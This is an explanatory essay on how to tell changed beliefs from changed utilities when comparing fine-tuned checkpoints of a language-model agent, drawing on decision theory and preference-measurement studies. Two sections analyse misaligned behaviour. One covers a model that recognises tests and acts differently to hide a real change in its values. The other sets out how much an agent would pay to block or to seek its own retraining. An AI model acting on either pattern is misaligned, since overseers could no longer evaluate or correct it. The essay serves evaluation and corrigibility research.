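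For the most capable models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers provided together. Predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models' probabilities were much less informative.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three equivalent ways: as an instruction to act above a probability of 20%, as a bet that wins four points or loses one, and as a rule that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail, responded to all three in nearly the same way. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question involved a bet, which could reflect either inconsistency or risk aversion.

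The developer can use this kind of threshold to compare checkpoints. She gives the model many maintenance reports, some encouraging and some worrying, and records its credence and decision for each one. With the original utilities, the model switches to running the job at a credence of about 0.56. New beliefs may change the credence it forms from a report, but they don't change this threshold. If the utility of "job runs, backup fails" rises from −10 to −4, the threshold falls to 1/3. Smolin and Wilder estimated thresholds for different models rather than for two checkpoints of one model.

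Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations prevents one answer from influencing the other, but the probability stated in one conversation may differ from the one behind the decision in the other. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, roughly half the variation in their stated probabilities for that case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. The developer can average over many conversations to compare checkpoints, but to explain a single decision, she should save the model's reasoning and ask for both answers from that point.

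Since stated probabilities are imperfect, she should also predict the earlier checkpoint's decisions from that checkpoint's credences and utilities. If the method is off by 15 percentage points there, a similar error at the later checkpoint is not evidence of a utility change. Even this comparison fails if training changed how the model reports its credences, and Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities. In the worked example, reporting 0.7 while acting on 0.9 was enough to produce the whole unexplained difference.

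### How much preferences vary without training

The developer also needs to know how much a checkpoint's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. If she asks the later checkpoint about the job 100 times, the 74% prediction has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. An observed 94% is too far from 74% for this variation to explain, but random variation between answers is only one source of noise.

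*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured two sources of preferences among films. When researchers repeated the procedure, the average correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across eight models (1 would mean identical rankings). When they reworded the question for the four largest models, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.88. Rewording therefore changed the rankings about as much as running the procedure again.

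Other choices depend more on presentation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, varying the order, the labels and the surrounding story. Changing the story shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. In a model whose choices shift that much, the wording alone could produce the 20-point difference in the worked example.

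Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated programming text. The fall in the exchange rates under a different prompt doesn't contradict this, because a ranking can stay similar while the gaps in utility change size. The developer's predictions depend on the size of those gaps, so a high correlation between rankings isn't enough for her.

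The order of the options matters most when a model has no strong preference. GPT-4o then tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, which improved their predictions of new choices. Without averaging, a checkpoint that merely switched its default letter from "A" to "B" would seem to have reversed its preferences.

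A developer who can read the model's probability for each possible reply doesn't have to estimate it from repeated answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses these probabilities to test for indifference, since an indifferent model with no bias towards either position should give each label a probability of one half.

Some variation may come from fitting a single set of utilities to a model that uses several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If a model uses different rankings in different settings, training could change how often it uses each one without changing the rankings. The fitted utilities would then change, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model had acquired new values.

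A developer can check for such problems by measuring the same utility in two ways. Ford and colleagues asked models for the dollar value of single items and, separately, for the payment that would make up for receiving one item instead of another. The payment should equal the difference between the two values. She can apply the same test to a model's own preferences before relying on the fitted numbers.

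### Values before and after fine-tuning

Several studies have measured how training changes the preferences or opinions that models express. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles from US census data and recorded the citizens' votes on pairs of outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to match the votes. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on questions outside the training set rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

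The training clearly changed which outcomes the model chose. The researchers interpret this as rewriting its utilities, but the model might instead have changed its expectations about what the outcomes would lead to, or learned to predict the assembly's answers without adopting its values. Its free-form answers offer some evidence about the last possibility. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended questions before training and 30.0% afterwards, so the new utilities predicted such answers slightly less well than the old ones had.

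*Value Drifts* (2025) follows models through the stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, had the largest effect on the values the models expressed. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, then changed those values very little with widely used datasets, because the better and worse replies expressed similar values. Datasets whose paired replies differed more in the values they expressed did shift the models' values. A developer with limited time should therefore start by comparing checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning.

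*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares how often preferences flip under different sequences of training, and checks its results against different random seeds and prompt wordings. The developer of the overnight model could repeat the training with another seed to check whether a change comes from the training data or from chance in one run.

None of these studies separates a utility change from a belief-driven change in the way described here. Doing so would require measuring credences and outcome utilities at both checkpoints and testing whether the new credences alone account for the new choices. Until someone does this, reports that fine-tuning changed a model's "values" may describe changed beliefs, changed utilities or both.

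A developer can test the procedure on changes she makes herself. She could train one copy of the model on records showing that the backup power is reliable, and train another to treat a failed job as harmless. The procedure should attribute most of the change in the first copy's choices to its new credences, but leave much of the change in the second copy's choices unexplained by credences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training a model towards a chosen degree of risk aversion, which suggests that the second kind of change is feasible. If the procedure can't tell the two kinds of change apart, she has no reason to trust it on training whose effects she doesn't know.

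### Answers that do not match actions

Even a very good fit may describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tried to go further by asking, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But critics pointed out that no painting was at risk and that a model can easily recognise a hypothetical question. The result shows that two kinds of answer are consistent, which is weaker evidence of a preference than an action with consequences would be.

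Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of a model's work and found that it did not improve when they promised an outcome the model ranked highly. Other parts of the prompt did affect quality. In 61.2% of comparisons, blind judges preferred the work of a model told it was "world-class" to that of one told it was "skilled". Work whose success would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no such consequence.

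Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore be a better guide to decisions that resemble the questions used to fit them. The overnight job involves a choice between accepting and declining, so it is closer to refusing a request than to writing an essay. The developer should still observe that choice in the system that will run the job, with its usual instructions and tools, because the system might behave differently when answering a questionnaire.

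When a model's answers don't match its actions, measurements based on its answers can miss a real change or show a false one. For example, training might teach the model to say that a failed job is terrible without making it less willing to risk one. The utilities fitted to its answers would then change, but the credence at which it accepts real jobs would not. A developer who cares about what the model will do should give more weight to the measurement from real jobs.

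### When the model thinks it is in a test

A model's credence that it is in a test can change its choices like any other credence. Suppose the model has its original utilities and a credence of 0.9 in the backup power. On a real night, running the job is better by 6.2. In a test, no real job is at stake, and suppose the model prefers to look cautious, so that declining is better by 4. If t is its credence that it is in a test, the advantage of running the job is

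6.2 × (1 − t) − 4t = 6.2 − 10.2t

| Credence that it is in a test | Advantage of running the job | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | Accept |
| 0.8 | −2.0 | Decline |

If training makes the model better at recognising tests, t might rise from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer who doesn't account for this will see the model stop accepting the job even though its credence in the backup power hasn't changed. She may conclude that it now cares more about power failures. But it will still run the job on a real night if it recognises that the night is real.

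This is the problem of a partition that is too coarse. Each night has a real version and a test version, and the model's preferences within each version have not changed. The developer would like to ask for the model's credence that it is in a test, but asking suggests to the model that it is in one. Telling the model that the situation is real may not help either, since a test could include the same statement.

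She can instead vary how realistic the situation looks while keeping the job, the power supply and the stakes the same. For example, she could compare short artificial questions with requests copied from the system's normal operation. If the two checkpoints differ on the artificial questions but agree on the realistic ones, the difference is more plausibly due to a change in the model's beliefs about tests than to a change in how much it minds losing power. The comparison is less useful if the later checkpoint can tell that the realistic requests are also tests.

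A model that recognises a test can also hide a real change of utility. It could give its old answers about outcomes and decline the job whenever it suspected a test. The procedure would then find no remainder, even if the model would run the job on a night when it knew the backup had failed. Finding no remainder is therefore weaker evidence of stable values when the model can recognise the test.

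## Modelling changes that new information does not explain

If new credences and measurement error do not fully explain why two checkpoints make different choices, the developer of the overnight agent needs a way to represent a change in utilities. Some economists would tell her to keep looking for a change in belief instead.

### Becker's thesis

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain all behaviour with tastes that never change and are the same for everyone. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), describe how Stigler and Becker dealt with addiction and fashion, which look like counterexamples. On this account, a heroin user has always wanted a good called euphoria, which heroin helps to produce. Consuming euphoria now makes it more costly to produce later, so someone whose demand for euphoria barely responds to cost takes more and more heroin. People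 who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s still want social distinction, but now need a different suit to get it.

The false alarm about interrupted jobs had the same form, since a new belief about whether those jobs resume looked like a new utility.

Strohmaier and Messerli reply that finding a model with fixed tastes doesn't show that the model is true. They quote Bradley's objection that the beliefs such a model needs may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste it avoids. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about a very large number of finely described alternatives, which is psychologically implausible. Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that heroin alters the brain that holds a person's preferences, so it would be surprising if it left every basic preference unchanged. A similar argument applies to fine-tuning, which alters the weights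 that produce an AI system's choices.

As with the snake in the house, learning something can also cause a change that the information does not justify. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who learns from a letter that a loved one has died and loses all interest in social events.

Becker's thesis is still a good first hypothesis, because it suggests beliefs the developer can check. If the agent's credence that an interrupted job will resume has not changed, she can reject that explanation and try another.

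### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley assesses the thesis by comparing three models. Classical conditioning allows only the agent's information to change. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in its prior beliefs, and generalised conditioning allows changes in its basic desires as well.

Generalised conditioning represents a utility change as a shift in the values of the cells of a partition. If credences stay the same, the update rule given earlier reduces to a form that Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, derives:

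w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

Each proposition's value changes by the average change in the cells' values, weighted by how probable each cell is given that proposition. For the agent that came to value working power for its own sake, A rises from 6 to 9 on the fixed scale and not-A stays at −5. At a credence of 0.5, running the job rises from 0 to 1.5 and leaving it alone rises from 1 to 2.5, so the agent still declines the job. But guaranteed power is now worth 10.5 to the agent instead of 9, because it could then run the job at a value of 13 instead of leaving it alone at 2.5.

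The change does favour one option if that option makes working power more probable. If a technician comes in only on nights when the job runs, the credence in A is 0.9 given that the job runs and 0.5 given that it doesn't. Running the job then gains 2.7 from the same change, while leaving it alone gains 1.5.

With the cells A and not-A, this model cannot represent an agent that used to refuse the job on the supposition that the backup fails and now accepts it. That preference lies inside a cell, and the model holds such preferences constant. The developer can get around this by choosing different cells. If she makes "the job runs and the backup fails" a cell of its own and raises its value from −10 to 4.4, the formula gives

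w(X) = 0 + 14.4 × 0.5 = 7.2

which matches the value found earlier for the agent whose utility had changed.

Grüne-Yanoff cites a result of Bradley's that some partition will always connect an agent's old attitudes to its new ones. This makes the model very general, but it can also make it uninformative. If every outcome has its own cell, there are no preferences between outcomes inside the cells, so the model is compatible with any change. The developer simply gets back the new utilities she entered. The model is testable only when she chooses a coarser partition in advance and predicts that preferences inside each cell will survive the training.

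The basic formula also assumes that the agent has a value for everything before and after the change. In *Preference Kinematics*, also from 2009, Bradley extends his approach to preferences that an agent gains or loses. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that his later version treats an undecided agent as a group of "avatars" with different utilities. The agent has a preference only where all its avatars agree, and it makes up its mind by dropping some of them. When an agent discovers a new possibility, such as backup power at half strength, Bradley has it keep its old attitudes on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. This preserves its existing judgements but doesn't supply a utility for half power.

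### Revising a ranking with as little change as possible

Sven Ove Hansson's approach starts from the agent's ranking instead of its utilities. He adapted it from a theory of belief revision called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The agent adopts a new preference, then adjusts its other preferences just enough to make them consistent again. In the basic version, the best adjustment reverses the fewest comparisons between pairs of alternatives. The agent can also mark some alternatives as open to revision, so that it changes preferences among those before any others.

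Suppose retraining gives the overnight agent one new preference. It would now rather run a job that loses power than leave the job undone on a night when the power works. To keep the table short, "both" means that the job runs and the backup works, "job only" that the job runs and the backup fails, "power only" that the backup works without a job, and "neither" that there is no job and no power. If "both" stays at the top, three strict rankings include the new preference:

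| How the agent adjusts | New ranking, best to worst | Comparisons reversed | Utilities that fit, in the same order | Choice if the backup fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change yet | both, power only, neither, job only | 0 | 10, 2, 0, −10 | Leave it |
| Raises "job only" | both, job only, power only, neither | 2 | 10, 4.4, 2, 0 | Run it |
| Lowers "power only" | both, neither, job only, power only | 2 | 10, 0, −10, −12 | Leave it |
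| Does both of these | both, job only, neither, power only | 3 | 10, 4.4, 0, −2 | Run it |

Hansson's rule excludes the last ranking because that ranking reverses more comparisons than consistency requires. Generalised conditioning excludes none of the rankings, because it takes the new utilities as an input, so someone has to choose a ranking before using it.

Once the developer has those utilities, she can learn more from generalised conditioning. If the agent has lowered the utility of "power only" to −12, it will run the job at any credence in A above about 0.31. If the new utility is −20, the threshold is 0.25. The ranking is the same in both cases, so Hansson's model represents them identically, even though the agent would choose differently at a credence of 0.28.

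Hansson's rule also leaves a tie between raising "job only" and lowering "power only". The tie matters for safety, because the first agent will run a job on a night when it knows the backup has failed and the second won't. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, break such ties by ranking the agent's old comparisons by importance. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Accept the new preference, together with every old comparison that does not conflict with it.
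2. Take the disputed comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, starting with the most important.
3. Add each one unless it would create a cycle. If equally important comparisons would create a cycle together, leave them all out.

The disputed comparisons here are "power only" over "neither" and "neither" over "job only". If the agent gives priority to the first comparison, it raises "job only" in its ranking. If it gives priority to the second, it lowers "power only". If the two are equally important, it gives up both and no longer ranks "neither" against "power only" or "job only".

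An observer can also infer which comparisons an agent treats as important from the ones it keeps. The procedure starts with a complete ranking but can produce an incomplete one, so it is unclear how to apply it a second time unless the ranking of comparisons has no ties.

### Criticisms of the Bayesian model

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with Hansson's and makes four criticisms of Bradley's. He thinks it is unrealistic, because a change often starts with a single preference. Someone who reverses her preference between two of the 23 dishes on a menu wants to know what follows for the other dishes, but Bradley's model requires new values for the whole menu as input. He therefore also criticises the model for omitting an important mechanism, the way one reversal forces others.

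His third criticism is that the model leaves out information the agent already has, including which new ranking is closest to the old one and which alternatives the agent has never compared. For example, someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but has never compared Afghan with Chinese. She comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. She can accept both changes without giving up any other preference, but someone who had also preferred Afghan to Chinese could not. Hansson's model can represent this difference if it doesn't require preferences to be transitive, but a single desirability function can't, because it compares every pair.

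The fourth criticism concerns attempts to repair the model by measuring the distance between desirability functions. Grüne-Yanoff tries counting how many alternatives receive a new value. By that measure, moving the best of four restaurants to the bottom is a minimal change because only one value changes, even though three comparisons are reversed. He also tries adding up the sizes of the changes, as Bradley suggested to him. In his example with three restaurants, this gives the same total for a complete reversal of the ranking as for the two smaller revisions.

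A defender of Bradley can reply that Hansson's basic rule is ambiguous too, as the tie in the overnight example shows. Haret and Wallner resolve the ambiguity with extra information about which comparisons matter most, and a Bayesian can likewise use extra information about the new utilities. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that his comparison mostly disadvantages the Bayesian model, which can handle much richer inputs. He also concedes that Hansson's model has trouble with preferences that depend on beliefs about consequences, and with reasons for making a larger change. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who stops liking one has a reason to reconsider the other.

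The criticisms also depend on whether agents should change as little as possible. Grüne-Yanoff argues that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, and that long-term plans need stability. The first argument may not apply to a language model, because there is little reason to think that training edits its comparisons one at a time. The argument from stability is stronger, because people who rely on a system want a correction to one preference to leave the others unchanged. A developer can therefore reasonably aim for minimal change, but she should not assume that training will achieve it.

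### Reasons and commitments

None of these models explains why a preference changes. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Dietrich and List's explanation, which is based on reasons. Each alternative has properties, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks sets of properties, and the agent prefers whichever alternative has the higher-ranked set of motivating properties.

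For example, suppose the overnight agent considers only nights when the backup fails. Running the job has the property "work attempted", and leaving it alone has the property "no work lost". The weighing relation ranks "no work lost" above "work attempted", and "work attempted" above having neither property. If both properties motivate the agent, it leaves the job alone. If "no work lost" stops motivating it, leaving the job alone has no motivating property, so the agent runs the job. On this account, the old preference will return if something, such as a reminder in the agent's instructions, makes lost work matter to it again.

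Strohmaier and Messerli object that the weighing relation never changes. If it ranked "attempted" below having no properties at all, no change in what motivates the agent could make it prefer to run the job on these nights. They also think the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, so the account explains changes in preferences that derive from it but not in the most basic ones.

Strohmaier and Messerli's own proposal explains why the same experience changes one agent's preferences and not another's. Each experience has an intensity, and an agent is more committed to some preferences than to others. An experience changes an agent's preferences only if its intensity is at least as great as the agent's total commitment to the preferences it would have to give up. If several new rankings would accommodate the experience, the agent adopts the one that gives up the least commitment.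 In their example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics, and both witness a patient's death. The experience has an intensity of 7, while Doyle's commitment to his preference is 6 and Paris's is 8, so Doyle switches to physics and Paris does not.

This rule can also settle the tie in the overnight example. Suppose the agent has these commitments:

| Old preference | Difference in utility | Commitment |
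|---|---|---|
| "Power only" over "neither" | 2 | 5 |
| "Power only" over "job only" | 12 | 3 |
| "Neither" over "job only" | 10 | 2 |

Raising "job only" means giving up the last two preferences, which have a total commitment of 5. Lowering "power only" means giving up the first two, which have a total of 8. The agent therefore raises "job only" if the training's intensity is at least 5, and otherwise doesn't change. Commitment to a preference is different from its strength, and in this example the agent's weakest preference is the hardest to change. Similarly, most people would do little for an extra $10 in the bank but would need a very intense experience to stop preferring it.

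The main difficulty is measurement. If we can tell how intense an experience was only from whether it changed the agent, the theory explains nothing. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was, but admit that either quantity would be hard to measure. For a model in training, a developer could count the examples it takes to reverse a preference. But training adjusts weights in many small steps, so the probability of a choice may shift gradually, whereas the commitment model allows a preference only to change or stay the same.

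### When the agent foresees the change

An agent that expects its utilities to change has to decide which ones to use when it plans. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a woman called Anne who would rather travel than settle down with a baby, but thinks she would prefer the opposite if she had one. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs holds that she should maximise expected utility using her present credences and utilities. She could instead use the utilities she expects to have later, or combine them with her present ones.

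Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that an agent should combine its current credences with a weighted average of its past, present and future utilities. He compares a person to a corporate body made up of selves with different values. He requires the outcomes to specify everything that any of these selves cares about. Averaging the selves' values for a less detailed outcome, such as "the job runs", would mix in their different credences, repeating the copied-table error.

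Suppose the overnight agent has its original utilities today and a credence of 0.5 that the backup power will work. Tomorrow morning, retraining will raise the utility of "job runs, backup fails" from −10 to 4.4, and tomorrow night the agent will decide whether to run the job. Under its present utilities, running the job has an expected utility of 0 and leaving it alone has 1. Under the later utilities, the figures are 7.2 and 1. If the agent gives the later utilities a weight of m and its present ones a weight of 1 − m, running the job has an expected utility of 7.2m and leaving it alone still has 1, so the agent favours running the job when m is above about 0.14.

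The choice of utilities also affects whether the agent wants the retraining to happen. Tom Everitt and co-authors study a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward instead of doing its task. One remedy is for the agent to evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that is easier to satisfy. But if the agent also predicts that a new reward function will guide its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one. It doesn't have this reason if it plans as if the current function will continue to guide it.

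The overnight example shows the difference. The table assumes that the agent decides tomorrow using whatever utilities it has at that point, and that the agent in the last row gives the retrained utilities a weight of one half even if the retraining never happens.

| How the agent plans today | Value if retraining goes ahead | Value if the agent blocks it | What it would pay today |
|---|---|---|---|
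| Present utilities, expecting the change | 0 | 1 | Up to 1 to block it |
| Present utilities, ignoring the change | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Whichever utilities it will have later | 7.2 | 1 | Up to 6.2 to make sure of it |
| Equal mixture of present and later utilities | 3.6 | 1 | Up to 2.6 to make sure of it |

The agent in the first row knows that it will run the job after retraining, which is worth 0 by its present utilities. If it blocks the retraining, it keeps the 1 it would get from leaving the job alone. The agent in the second row wrongly expects to leave the job alone whether or not it is retrained, so it sees no benefit in interfering. An agent that uses its later utilities has no reason to resist this retraining, but it has a reason to seek it, and more generally to seek whatever utilities are easiest to satisfy. This is another form of the problem of steering a value-learning process.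 A mixture of present and later utilities can give the agent a reason to resist retraining or a reason to seek it, depending on the weights.

An agent that ignores the change can waste resources. Suppose it can spend 0.5 today on preparations that will be worth 2 tomorrow, but only if the job does not run. It makes the preparations because it expects not to run the job. Tomorrow it runs the job, and the preparations are wasted. A designer who wants an agent that does not resist correction may accept some such waste, although the agent could still interfere with the retraining for other reasons or by accident.

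The agent may not know what the retraining will do. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that Pettigrew handles unknown future utilities by including them in the description of the outcome and assigning them probabilities. If there is only a 50% chance that the retraining will change the agent's utilities, the agent in the first row values letting it proceed at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it would give up as much as 0.5 in utility to block it. L. A. Paul, whose work on life-changing experiences prompted this debate, doubts that someone can learn from evidence about other people what her own new life will be worth to her. The overnight agent faces a milder version of that problem, because the developer can measure what the same training did to other copies.

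### Fine-tuning and learning in deployment

Generalised conditioning over complete outcomes is the best of these models for recording what fine-tuning has done, because fine-tuning can change credences and utilities together and this approach represents them separately. The developer can measure the new utilities, so she doesn't need a rule for choosing among possible rankings. But to predict the effects of fine-tuning, she needs a further assumption, such as minimal change or a fixed set of commitments.

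A deployed system often learns without any change to its weights. When it reads a maintenance report or stores a fact in memory, its preferences can change because its credences do, so classical or Jeffrey conditioning is the natural model. If a user gives it a new priority that overrides an old one, Haret and Wallner's procedure fits better. Their examples include a web page that reorders its results to suit a user. Dietrich and List's account may suit preferences that appear or disappear depending on how a prompt is worded. If a deployed system keeps updating its weights, the developer should treat those updates as fine-tuning.

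The evidence for these matches is mostly indirect. Grüne-Yanoff tests his two models on invented cases, Haret and Wallner prove theorems about their procedure, and Strohmaier and Messerli call for experiments on theirs. The fine-tuning studies described earlier do not separate utilities from credences, but one is relevant to minimal change. In that study, training a model to match the simulated citizens' assembly also changed its answers to new questions. This suggests that changes can spread further than consistency requires, although the new questions may have resembled the old ones.

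A developer could test this more directly by training a model to reverse one comparison and measuring all the others before and after. Hansson's rule predicts that only the reversals needed for consistency will occur. Generalised conditioning with a partition chosen in advance predicts that preferences inside each cell will stay the same. The commitment model predicts that preferences that take more training to reverse in one copy of a checkpoint will also take more in another copy.
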